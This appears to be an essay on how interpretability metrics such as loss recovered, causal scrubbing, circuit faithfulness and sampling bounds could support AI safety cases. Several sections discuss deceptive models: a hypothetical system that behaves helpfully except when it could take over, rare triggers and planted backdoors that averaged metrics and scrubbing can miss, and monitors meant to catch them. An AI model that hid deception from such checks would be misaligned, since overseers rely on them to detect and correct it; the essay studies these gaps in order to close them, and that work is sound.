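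The choice of baseline can affect the percentage of loss recovered more than the explanation does. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2 and an explanation raises it to 3. One common baseline sets all the activity at some layer of the network to zero, which might raise the loss to 13. The explanation then recovers 91% of the loss. With a baseline loss of 7 it would recover 80%, and with a baseline loss of 4 only 50%. Someone who sees only "91% recovered" can't work out how much worse the model became.

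Researchers used causal scrubbing to test an explanation of a small transformer trained to check whether brackets balance. Causal scrubbing replaces activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from other inputs. As a baseline, they paired the network's answers with the labels of other, randomly chosen strings. Because the network was very confident, this pairing produced many confident errors, which have a very high cross-entropy loss. The final explanation recovered 72% of the loss relative to this baseline.

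The loss itself was 1.22. In the dataset, 26% of strings were balanced, so a constant guess of 26% for every string has a loss of

−(0.26 · ln 0.26 + 0.74 · ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573.

The explanation therefore did worse than a constant guess that ignores the string. If we use that guess as the baseline and take the network's own loss to be about zero, loss recovered becomes roughly −113%.

The researchers still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed network remained very confident when it was wrong, and they expected that rescaling its confidence would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. This is plausible because a few overconfident mistakes can greatly increase the average loss. But researchers should then report the loss after rescaling, alongside that of the constant guess.

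### Converting lost performance into training compute

Raw differences in loss can also be misleading. For a language model, going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is a much greater deterioration than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further improvement takes more computing power (compute) as the loss falls. We can account for this by dividing the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the degraded model's loss by the compute used to train the original.

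Suppose, as an invented example, that loss can't fall below 1.7, and that each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining loss above that floor. The original model has a loss of 2.0, which is 0.3 above the floor. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would be 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43 above the floor, so its loss would be about 2.13. An explanation that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.13 recovers 99% of the loss when measured against a baseline loss of 13, but it only performs as well as a model trained with 90% less compute.

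The real figures come from sparse autoencoders, not from extracted programs. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activity at one layer of a model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. When its reconstruction replaced the original activity, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. An informal estimate put most other autoencoders of that generation at between 1% and 10%, or lower. These figures all come from replacing the activity at a single layer. An extracted program of a whole language model would have to replace every layer, so there is no reason to expect it to do better.

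Converting losses to compute requires a reliable curve relating the two for the model in question, which researchers often don't have. The result is also still an average, so two degraded models with equal losses may have lost different abilities. One sensible suggestion is to test the degraded model subject by subject and talk to it to find out what it does worse.

An explanation could recover nearly all of a large model's loss and still leave out any deceptive behaviour, because a small part of the model may be enough to predict most common words. Misleading an overseer presumably takes more ability than that.

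### Equal losses and different outputs

Loss compares outputs with the correct answers, so two functions can have the same loss without resembling each other. Suppose a network computes sin(x) on data where the correct answer is always 0. Its squared error, averaged over a full cycle, is ½. A program that computes cos(x) has the same average error, so it recovers 100% of the loss whatever the baseline. But the average squared difference between sin(x) and cos(x) is 1, twice the error of either function.

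If a network and a program each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, we can't tell from their accuracy how often they agree. They may make the same mistakes and agree on every input, or make mistakes on different inputs and disagree on 20% of them. The maximum possible disagreement shrinks as both become more accurate, but the remaining errors often include the violations that a safety case is about.

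A drawback of comparing outputs directly is that matching every output requires us to explain noise. An untrained network with random parameters does nothing interesting, but it still gives a particular output for every input, and a program would need a great deal of arbitrary detail to reproduce those outputs. Comparing losses instead avoids this problem, because the random network performs no better than chance and so has no good performance to explain.

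This is a good reason to use loss to explain why a network performs well. But the bound in the transfer argument contains the probability that M and P disagree, and no value of loss recovered can replace that probability. We also can't assume that apparent noise is harmless, because a rare violation may look like a random quirk until someone examines it.

A program can also match a network's outputs without explaining the network completely. Suppose a network adds up three components, two that each contribute sin(x) and one that contributes −sin(x), so that it outputs sin(x). A program with a single sin(x) component is perfectly faithful on these inputs, but it omits two components that happen to cancel. If an unusual input switches off the third component, the network outputs 2 sin(x) while the program still outputs sin(x). Reporting several measures therefore helps, because an explanation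 that scores well on one and badly on all the others has probably been tuned to that one.

### What a higher target costs

The last few percentage points of fidelity can cost more than all the rest. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured this for circuits in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that has occurred only once. The score of a circuit was

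faithfulness = (Y_circuit − Y_corrupt) / (Y_full − Y_corrupt),

where Y is the average preference for the right name over the wrong one. Y_full is its value for the intact network, and Y_corrupt is its value when all the activity comes from prompts with the names swapped. This has the same form as loss recovered, so it also depends on a baseline and can hide differences on individual prompts.

Elimadi ranked the network's 32,491 connections by their estimated importance and kept more and more of them until the score reached each target. The comparison included a second version of the model that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on inputs altered slightly to make the model fail. The table gives the number of connections needed.

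| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

For the standard model, raising the target from 85% to 95% made the circuit 16 times larger. The larger circuit contained about half of all the connections in the network, so it was hardly a simplification. The experiment tried only certain sizes, each about double the one before, so the true factor could be as low as eight. A standard model trained on a different collection of text needed 8,000 connections at 95%.

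The adversarially trained model needed only twice as many connections at 95% as at 85%. Other adversarially trained versions also needed far fewer connections than the standard model at 95%. The number of connections needed to reach a high target therefore depends on the network, and developers may be able to lower it through training. Such training may also reduce performance. On a separate task, choosing a year later than a given one, the adversarially trained model scored 0.44 and the standard model 0.67.

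These results are for one task, and ranking connections by estimated importance may not find the smallest circuit. They also count connections in a circuit, not lines in a program. The three-line programs for the most frequent character, with match accuracies of 0.99 and 1.00, show that a short program can closely match a small network on a simple task. But the published match accuracies have only two decimal places, so we can't tell from them whether a program that agreed with its network on 99.99% of inputs would still be short enough to read.

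## Deciding how much may stay unexplained

Making an extracted program more faithful usually makes it longer, so at some point a reviewer has to accept that part of the network's behaviour will stay unexplained. Researchers disagree about how small that part must be to conclude that the network isn't deceptive. The answer depends largely on how often a deceptive network would behave differently from an ordinary one.

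### A perfect explanation of a dangerous system

*vojtakovarik's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a superintelligent system, X, whose aims conflict with ours. X behaves exactly like a helpful assistant, A, except in situations where it could take over the world. On ordinary data, "X is behaving as A" explains 100% of the loss, because X and A do the same things there. But people who relied on that explanation could die, unless they ran the explanation itself in place of X.

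Measuring the percentage of loss explained could therefore reveal X only if the measurement covered the inputs that matter. vojtakovarik concludes that, because we can't tell in advance which inputs those are, we would have to explain all of the loss on all possible inputs. This amounts to requiring worst-case agreement with no limit on the domain.

He concluded that the percentage of loss explained can track scientific progress but isn't enough for guarantees. He had first written that it is not a good metric for interpretability, but he narrowed that claim after agreeing with commenters that explaining a high share of the loss in terms people can understand would be impressive, at least on tasks with no known good algorithm.

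One commenter accepted the narrower claim but still defended very high percentages. If researchers explain 99.9% of a model's loss on its training distribution and confirm that the explanation matches what happens inside the model, they probably understand almost everything interesting that training put there. In typical stories about deceptive models, the model reasons about deception on a fairly large share of inputs, so such an explanation would probably have to include enough of the mechanism to reveal the deception. The commenter added that the missing 0.1% could still be fatal. Deception might also have entered the model by some route other than ordinary training, such as a planted backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret input sets off).

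The first position depends on the assumption that deception needs a trigger that never appears in ordinary data, and the second on the assumption that deception is a frequent computation. Neither side offered an experiment to show which assumption is more realistic.

The commenter's argument needs more than frequent computation, though. Suppose X checks on every input whether it could take over the world, and on ordinary data the answer is always no. The part of the network that does the checking then always outputs "behave as A". An explanation can replace that output with a constant and lose nothing. The pruning method of Huang and colleagues could therefore delete the whole check, however often the network ran it.

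High loss recovered implies that we have found the deception only if the deception changes the outputs on common inputs or shares machinery with useful work. The second is quite plausible. A model might use the same planning to write software as to plan a takeover, and nobody could then explain how it writes software without explaining the planning. But a reader of the explanation would still have to recognise what else the planning could do.

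### A dormant trigger in the average loss

Suppose a trigger occurs on one input in a million, and on all other inputs the program matches the network exactly. When the trigger occurs, the network is certain of an output that the program considers almost impossible, with a probability of about two in a billion. This corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 nats (the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms). The average divergence is

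20 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00002 nats.

If the network's average loss is 2 nats, this is 0.001% of it.

A target of 99.9% loss recovered allows a much larger gap than this. If the baseline loss is 13 nats, as in one of the earlier examples, the explanation may add 0.1% of the 11-nat difference between the baseline's loss and the network's, which is 0.011 nats. If each trigger raises the loss by its full divergence, that leaves room for 550 one-in-a-million triggers, or for one trigger that occurs on one input in 1,800. To exclude a single one-in-a-million trigger, the target would have to be above 99.9998%.

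The loss may not rise, because the data may contain an ordinary, helpful answer after the trigger. The program then predicts that answer better than the deceptive network does, so the program has the lower loss and scores slightly above 100%.

An explanation that omits deception can fail the 99.9% test, however, if the deception is common. If it changes the outputs on one input in a hundred, and omitting it adds only 2 nats on each of those inputs, the average rises by 0.02 nats, which is nearly twice the allowance.

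Important abilities may also contribute little to the loss, even if they aren't dormant. In an online discussion, one researcher guessed that 20% of a model's circuits account for 80% of what it does, and argued that understanding these would give a good chance of catching deception, since deception requires coordination across the whole network. Another replied that a lot of very important cognition goes into the last 0.01 bits (about 0.007 nats) of a language model's loss. A 99.9% explanation could omit all of this cognition if the baseline loss is 13, but would have to include most of it if the baseline loss is 4, because only 0.002 nats could then go unexplained.

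### How causal scrubbing tests an explanation

The commenter's argument for 99.9% assumed that somebody had checked the explanation against the inside of the model. Without this check, a high percentage can be easy to reach. For example, a programmer can write a sorting program that performs as well as a network trained to sort. The program then explains all of the network's loss, even if the programmer has never looked at the network. This is especially concerning for extracted programs, because so far they mostly perform tasks that people already know how to program.

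Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, propose a way to test a hypothesis about what each part of a network computes. The researcher changes everything inside the network that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. If performance suffers, something is wrong with the hypothesis.

As an example, suppose a network receives three numbers and answers yes or no. The hypothesis is that part A determines whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and the network answers yes if both are. The third number plays no role. We can scrub this hypothesis as follows:

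1. Draw an input from the distribution, say (5, 2, 8). Under the hypothesis, A's result is "greater" and B's is "not greater".
2. Find another input for which A's result should be the same, say (9, 7, 1). Run the network on it and record the activity of A.
3. Find a separate input for which B's result should be the same, say (4, 1, 6), and record the activity of B.
4. For the parts that should play no role, record the activity on a randomly drawn input.
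5. Put all the recorded activity into the network and let it compute an answer.
6. Repeat this for many inputs and average the loss.

If the hypothesis is right, the network still answers "no" to the first input, although almost everything inside it now comes from other inputs. But if A passes on the number itself, and later layers add it to the second number, replacing 5 with 9 can change the answer, and the average loss goes up. When a hypothesis has several stages, the procedure works backwards from the output and draws new inputs at every stage. The percentage of loss recovered compares the scrubbed network's loss with the original's.

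*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes trials of the method on small artificial computations for which the researchers knew the right explanation. One computation added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tested 24 hypotheses about that order. The right order gave a mean squared error of zero, while randomly shuffling the correct answers gave 68.2. Swapping the first two digits didn't increase the error, since their sum is the same either way. Other changes did, and hypotheses with more mistakes had larger errors, so the score was a good guide here to how wrong each hypothesis was.

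A reviewer could scrub an extracted program the same way if each of its variables corresponded to a known part of the network. Huang and colleagues' D-RASP programs should suit this well because their variables come from particular routes through the network.

### What causal scrubbing can miss

Causal scrubbing can accept a false hypothesis because the quantity it explains is an average, in which errors can cancel. *Causal scrubbing*, an appendix to the method, describes this quantity as an expected value over a distribution.

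One of the artificial computations in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* adds up a list of numbers and then mistakenly adds 2, so its answer is always 2 too high. The last number in the list is either −1 or +1, with equal probability. A false hypothesis is that the computation ignores this last number. To test it, we replace the last number with the last number from another list:

- Half the time, the two are the same and the error is still 2.
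- A quarter of the time, −1 replaces +1. This lowers the answer by 2, which happens to make it correct.
- A quarter of the time, +1 replaces −1, and the error grows to 4.

The average error after scrubbing is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2, the same as before. The false hypothesis therefore recovers 100% of the loss, even though scrubbing changed the answer on half of the lists.

The researchers recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, where the cancellation is obvious. They also found that cancellation is more likely when a network performs badly, because scrubbing can then correct some of the network's mistakes by accident. For a safety argument, we could instead compare the scrubbed outputs directly with the network's original outputs. In this example, they would disagree 50% of the time.

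The method also can't separate hypotheses that make the same claims at the level of detail under test. If the hypothesis is that part of a network sorts a list, scrubbing accepts it whichever sorting algorithm the network uses. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* pointed out that making the hypothesis more detailed can fix this. If it specifies the steps of quicksort and the network uses mergesort, the hypothesis fails the test. The commenter also described scrubbing as a way of computing a prediction from a hypothesis. A failed prediction is strong evidence against the hypothesis, but false hypotheses sometimes lead to true predictions.

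Two algorithms that give the same outputs on every test input may still differ on other inputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes an interpretation as "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

The remaining hypotheses are correct in what they claim but omit something important. Suppose part of X detects opportunities to take over, and the hypothesis gives this part no role. Scrubbing replaces its activity with its activity on other inputs from the same distribution. If none of those inputs contains such an opportunity, the part is inactive on all of them and the replacement changes nothing. The hypothesis "X is behaving as A" passes, however finely we divide A into steps. So causal scrubbing can supply the check missing from the commenter's argument, but it doesn't help with dormant behavior unless the distribution contains the trigger.

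### Several programs for one network

Two extracted programs that each disagree with the network on at most a share δ of inputs can disagree with each other on up to 2δ, because wherever they differ, at least one of them must be wrong about the network. If each matches the network on 90% of inputs, they could give different outputs on 20% of inputs. One might never produce a harmful output while the other does so on one input in ten. A reviewer who saw only the first program would think the evidence supports a stronger safety claim than it does.

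Such differences can arise from choices that seem unimportant. In the method of Huang and colleagues, a high price on connections may remove a rare branch that a low price would keep. Pruning also uses random inputs, so repeating it on the same network with another random seed could lead to another program. (Training the network itself from another seed is a different matter, because this produces a new network.)

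The measurements of this kind of instability come from circuits. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 for each task, looked for a circuit with each set, and compared the connections in each pair of circuits. The leading existing method can find substantially different circuits when the examples change, even if they come from the same distribution. Their new method was at least as stable, and often more so.

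Changing the wording of the prompts had a more serious effect. When GPT-2 Small had to choose a singular or plural verb to match its subject, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits from the same group shared many connections, while circuits from different groups shared almost none. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network uses different circuits for different wordings, and they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task with countless possible wordings. If the same is true of extracted programs, a program based on one template may omit the mechanism that the network uses for another.

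They also found that a circuit with a good average score could have terrible scores on individual prompts. They think this is mostly harmless, because the score divides the circuit's effect by the network's effect. If the network's effect on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.03, the circuit appears to be off by 200%, though the difference is only 0.02. A safety reviewer could avoid this problem by looking at the absolute differences.

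Careful study of a single kind of network can also lead to competing explanations, even when the networks are small and mathematicians understand the task very well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this happening with networks trained on group operations, which are algebraic rules for combining two elements into a third. One team explained the learned algorithm using representation theory. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, which are subsets of a group. A third team then showed that both explanations were incomplete and developed a broader one that included them.

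Extracting several programs from the same network is a useful precaution. If they disagree on an input, at least one is wrong about the network, and a reviewer can run the network on that input to see which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the programs may all have omitted the same rare branch.

### Arguments about 99%

Researchers have argued about how much an explanation must cover. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) discusses whether attempts to reverse-engineer networks will help with safety. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, were sceptical, while Neel Nanda was more hopeful.

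Greenblatt suggested that an explanation of a large model should recover about 99% of its performance. He argued that crude explanations score well because the usual baselines are so poor. Relative to a baseline that replaces a model's activations with their average, even GPT-2 Small recovers most of GPT-4's performance. But people worry about GPT-4 because of abilities that GPT-2 Small lacks. By his rough estimate, an explanation that recovers less than 98%, measured against a baseline that uses only the frequencies of words or word pairs, performs no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovers 90% might cover only abilities that nobody considers dangerous.

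Nanda found this argument compelling but did not accept the figure. He replied that most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from a slight improvement everywhere. An explanation of those places could therefore be valuable even if its overall score were low. He also thought the tests might be partly responsible for low scores, because replacing one component's activity puts the rest of the network into states it doesn't normally enter. The sceptics saw no reason to blame the tests when the explanation might simply be wrong.

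Nanda did expect a standard of about 99.9% for one purpose, ruling out a deceptive feature by listing every feature in a model. So the two sides disagreed less about claims that something is absent from a network than they did in general. Nanda's defence of lower percentages works for claims about what a network contains, but not for the claim that a list of its features is complete.

The explanations they discussed were far below either figure. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. The participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* estimated that replacing these heads with Python code for exactly this rule would recover only 10 to 20% of what they contribute. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 Small that stops the model from copying earlier words when it shouldn't.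 Restricting the head to this behaviour recovered 77% of its effect, but a more specific account of how it works recovered only 30 to 40%. One of the sceptics said the right standard might be "many nines of reliability".

Rohin Shah, commenting on the discussion between ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, wrote that circuit researchers don't recover 99% of the loss with reasonably small circuits, even for parts of a model's behaviour. Another commenter considered 99% a sensible everyday standard but thought that many more nines might be necessary where a lot of information is involved. The programs that Huang and colleagues extracted do much better than these partial explanations, but on far simpler networks.

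In 2025, Nanda returned to the question in a post arguing that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He asked whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure they hadn't missed a deceptive circuit, but he didn't choose a number. When a reader suggested running only the 99.9% that researchers understood, he objected that this might include a long tail of rules of thumb that were each sensible alone but had a combined effect nobody could predict. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him that July, reported that Nanda had stopped hoping for complete reverse-engineering and now saw interpretability as one useful tool among many.

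### Finding nothing in part of a network

A percentage can also describe how much of a network researchers have searched. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a network's computations and reports finding no deception circuit, although there may be one in the other 70%.

We can calculate how much such a search should reassure us. Suppose that before the search we think there is a 10% chance that the network contains a deceptive mechanism. Suppose also that the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the network and that the team would certainly recognise it. If the team searches a share c of the network and finds nothing, the remaining probability is

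0.1 × (1 − c) / (0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9).

| Share searched | Probability that a deceptive mechanism remains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |
| 99.9% | 0.011% |

Searching 30% of the network hardly changes the probability. The table shows no single point at which the network becomes safe, so the acceptable gap depends on how much risk a safety case can tolerate. One participant in the 2023 discussion similarly suggested that researchers ask how strong the evidence of safety is at each level of explanation, instead of looking for a single threshold.

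The table assumes that deception is equally likely to be anywhere and that a team will recognise it when they find it. Both assumptions are generous. Researchers tend to explain common and tidy behaviour first, so deception that depends on a rare trigger is more likely to be in the part left unexplained. A team may also fail to recognise what they find. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a safety team examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds nothing that causes deception. The team misses features that contribute to deception but have harmless-sounding descriptions.

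Loss recovered also doesn't belong in the first column, because a mechanism can take up a large part of a network and contribute nothing to the average loss. The machinery for a dormant trigger might do this. So someone who has recovered 99% of the loss may have examined far less than 99% of the network.

One of the sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* doubted that interpretability would ever reduce the odds of deception by more than a factor of ten, even if the research went well. In our example, searching 90% of the network under ideal conditions gives a factor of ten. The sceptic's reason also applies to extracted programs. Suppose researchers explained 100% of a model by rewriting it as a huge program, with understandable variables and pieces that each make sense separately. The pieces might still interact in a way that amounts to scheming, and a reader could easily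 miss it. This may be a worry for a program of 2,000 lines, though it isn't for one of three.

An extracted program and the network may compute the same outputs in different ways, so searching the whole program is not the same as searching the network. Barez and colleagues suggest checking a simpler model that stands in for a network by intervening on both. For an extracted program, we would take the value of a variable on one input, insert it while the program processes another input, and make the corresponding change in the network. If the outputs change in the same way, this is evidence that the variable has a real counterpart in the network, but the network may still have mechanisms with no counterpart in the program.

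### Uses that can tolerate a gap

Some uses of a partial explanation need much less than 99%. Greenblatt suggested concentrating on tasks where a strong model far outperforms a weaker one. His illustrative scores on a set of interview-level programming problems were 50% for GPT-4 and 20% for GPT-3.5. An explanation that scored 40% would cover two thirds of the difference, so it would have to include something the weaker model lacked. He doubted that this would be any easier, because so much of the network contributes to programming.

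A reader of the discussion proposed a use that requires even less explanation. Suppose a model has one internal feature for "this statement is true" and another for "people believe this statement". The two features match on any examples that people can label, so a lie detector trained on those examples might rely on either one. Without explaining the rest of the model, researchers with a rough understanding of it could find all the features that fit the labels and trust a statement only if every one of them marks it as true. A critic replied that there might be 30,000 features that somewhat resemble truth, with no clear line between the real ones and the others.

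A partial explanation could also serve as a description of normal behaviour. One of the replies to vojtakovarik mentions mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to raise an alarm when a model does something that the explanation of its usual behaviour doesn't cover. This could work even against a dormant trigger. In the example above, the trigger adds only 0.00002 nats to the average, but the program and the network differ by 20 nats on the input where it occurs. A monitor that compares them on every input would detect the difference as soon as the trigger appeared and could withhold the output, but it would give no warning before the system was in use.

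## Looking for rare disagreements

A monitor detects a rare disagreement only when it happens. To find one before deployment, reviewers can run the program and the network on many random inputs or search for inputs on which the two differ. Random testing gives an upper limit on how often the program and the network disagree, but it may never include an input that causes a rare disagreement. A search may find such an input much sooner, but a search that finds nothing gives no upper limit.

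### What a clean test proves

Suppose we draw n inputs independently from D, and the program and the network agree on every one. If the true disagreement rate is δ, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − δ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−δn).

If the disagreement rate δ is 3/n, the chance that n samples show no disagreement is about e⁻³, or 5%, and it is smaller still if the rate is higher. So when n samples show no disagreement, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A bound of one in a million takes three million samples without a disagreement. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

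The rate claim worked out earlier requires a disagreement rate below 3 in 40,000, so about 40,000 samples with no disagreements would support it. Much smaller tests are weak evidence. One of the models that Lee and colleagues ran on every input failed on about one input in 8,000. A random test of 1,000 inputs would have missed all of these failures 88% of the time. The test would have needed about 24,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

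The rule also assumes that reviewers chose the program before they saw the test results. Suppose they test 20 candidate programs, each with a true disagreement rate of 3/n. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one program shows no disagreements is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Huang and colleagues' method chooses among many candidates by their measured match accuracy, so the chosen program needs a test on new samples. A program repaired after a disagreement needs one too. Reviewers should also set n in advance instead of adding samples until the bound is low enough. If they find one disagreement and leave the program unchanged, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

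The 95% means that a pair that disagrees more often than 3/n would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that a pair that has passed has a 95% chance of disagreeing less often than that, because that chance also depends on how likely such a disagreement rate seemed before the test.

Even a disagreement rate of one in a million may be too high. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, that rate would mean 1,000 disagreements daily. Establishing a bound of one in a billion would take three billion samples with no disagreement. At one second per sample, the testing would take 95 years, or five weeks with a thousand copies running in parallel.

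However, more computers can't fix a poor choice of D. If a trigger never comes up in ordinary conversation, we would learn almost nothing about it from three billion samples of such conversation.

### Limiting the size of a difference

The rule of three counts disagreements, so it needs a yes-or-no test for whether two outputs agree. When the outputs are probabilities, we may instead use a high percentile of the KL divergence, which bounds the divergence on all but the worst few inputs. If the 99th percentile is 0.5, the divergence is at most 0.5 on 99% of inputs.

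The 99th percentile of a sample may lie below the true one. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) therefore uses a value slightly higher in the sample. To bound the percentile p from above, the method sorts the n measured divergences from smallest to largest and takes the one in position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a chosen margin and the brackets mean rounding up. This value is too low only if at least k of the samples lie below the true percentile. Each sample does so with probability p, so the probability that the bound holds is that of a binomial variable with n trials and success probability p being at most k − 1.

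They calculated how many independent samples this takes:

| Percentile to bound | Confidence | Margin ε | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 |
| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 |
| 99th | 99% | 0.005 | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 |

With 59 samples and a margin of 0.04, the rule selects the largest value in the sample. It fails only if all 59 samples lie below the true 95th percentile, and the probability of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. This is the rule of three again, since 3/59 is about 0.05. With 1,049 samples, the rule selects the sixth-largest value, so a few outliers can't inflate the bound. This requires a larger sample than using the maximum, since the maximum of 299 samples would already bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence.

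These sample sizes look encouragingly small, but a bound on the 99th percentile puts no limit on the remaining 1% of inputs. We can see what this costs by combining it with Pinsker's inequality. If the divergence is at most k on a share p of inputs, then

|Pr(M bad) − Pr(P bad)| ≤ √(k / 2) + (1 − p),

because on the other inputs the two may differ completely. Even if k is zero, a bound on the 99th percentile can't rule out a difference of one percentage point. A rate claim of one in a million would need a bound on the 99.9999th percentile, which takes three million samples at the least.

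### Three circuits on their worst inputs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso then measured how far the worst cases of three published circuits lay from their averages. One circuit, in GPT-2 Small, performs the "John gave a drink to" task that Elimadi also used (indirect-object identification). Another, in a four-layer transformer, predicts which parameter the documentation of a Python function will describe next. The third, also in GPT-2 Small, completes a date range with a year later than the first one.

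To run a circuit on an input, they gave every connection outside the circuit the activity it had on a second input, built from the same template. For each task, they drew 1,000 inputs and 1,000 second inputs and tested all one million pairs. In a milder version, they matched the two inputs as the original circuit researchers had done, so that, for example, both sentences mentioned the same object and place. The table gives the KL divergence between the network's output and the circuit's.

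| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Mean, matched | Maximum, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

A divergence of 14.64 means that if the network were certain of its answer, the circuit would give that answer a probability of about one in two million (assuming natural logarithms). The averages in the harsher test are bad too, so a reviewer would have rejected these circuits without looking at the worst cases. But matching cut the mean for the indirect-object task by almost 90% and the maximum by only 40%, so the worst case went from about 3 times the mean to 15 times. Someone who saw only the matched average of 0.59 would have thought the circuit far more reliable than it was.

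The inputs on which the indirect-object circuit did worst looked harmless. In six of the ten worst pairs, the object was a kiss or a necklace, and the circuit did especially badly on sentences with these objects across the whole sample. The researchers suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. They didn't test this, and the worst pair involved a basketball. The network correctly completed that sentence with "Tiffany", while the circuit's top prediction was "them". The dataset contained only eight objects, so the circuit may do even worse on others.

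If the suggestion is right, this is a harmless example of a problem that worries safety reviewers, in which an explanation leaves out a mechanism that matters only on certain inputs. In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same second input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the function it was supposed to complete had no such parameter. The later-year circuit was much more reliable, and its top answer matched the network's even in its ten worst cases.

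The million pairs aren't independent, because each input appears in a thousand of them. The researchers suggest treating them as only 1,000 independent samples, which gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005. The maximum is just the largest value they found, so the true worst case may be worse.

Computing the KL divergence doesn't involve dividing by an effect, so these results can't be due to division by a very small one, which Wu, Tonin and Cevher blamed for most bad scores on individual prompts.

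Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested the same three circuits in another way in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Garriga-Alonso was also an author of this paper, which did not repeat the worst-case measurements. Like loss recovered, the test compares performance rather than outputs. If a circuit performs as well as the network, each should outperform the other on about half of all inputs. All three circuits failed, as did a fourth that other researchers had found in a trained model. The two circuits that passed came from transformers that researchers had built by compiling a known program, so the correct circuit was known in advance.

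All these results are about circuits. An extracted program runs without a second input, so the numbers don't apply to it. But like a circuit, it can leave out a rarely active mechanism.

### Searching for counterexamples

Random sampling is bad at finding disagreements that are rare and concentrated in unusual inputs. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a method that searches for disagreements as it extracts a finite automaton from a recurrent network that accepts or rejects strings. The method builds on Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns an automaton from information about whether given strings belong to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct, with a counterexample if it is not.

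The network supplies the first kind directly, since we can run it on any string. The second kind is much harder to get, because it amounts to deciding whether the automaton and the network agree on every string. Weiss and colleagues approximate it as follows:

1. L* proposes an automaton A that fits all the answers so far.
2. A second procedure builds a rough automaton B from the inside of the network, by dividing the network's possible internal states into regions and treating each region as one state.
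3. The method compares A with B. Where they disagree about a string, at least one of them must be wrong about the network.
4. It runs the network on that string. If A is wrong, the string is a counterexample and L* revises A. If B is wrong, the method divides one of the regions more finely.
5. It repeats these steps until A and B agree or time runs out.

Every counterexample from this procedure is a real disagreement, because step 4 checks it against the network. But Weiss and colleagues note that the procedure can miss disagreements, because the network may differ from both A and B even when they agree.

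They compared this search with random sampling on two networks that had learned to recognise balanced brackets among other letters. Both networks classified every one of about 44,600 training strings correctly. With the search, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings. With random sampling, agreement was 87.12% for one network and 94.19% for the other. For the first network, the search found ten counterexamples, each in 11 seconds or less, while random sampling found two in 400 seconds. Random strings almost never contain deeply nested brackets, so random sampling had little chance of showing that the automaton mishandled them.

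The search also found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. In another experiment, a network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the search soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. By the rule of three, 2,000 correct answers imply an error rate of at most 0.15%, but only on strings like those in the test set. The researchers had made the invalid test strings mainly by altering valid addresses, which rarely or never produces a string like "25.net".

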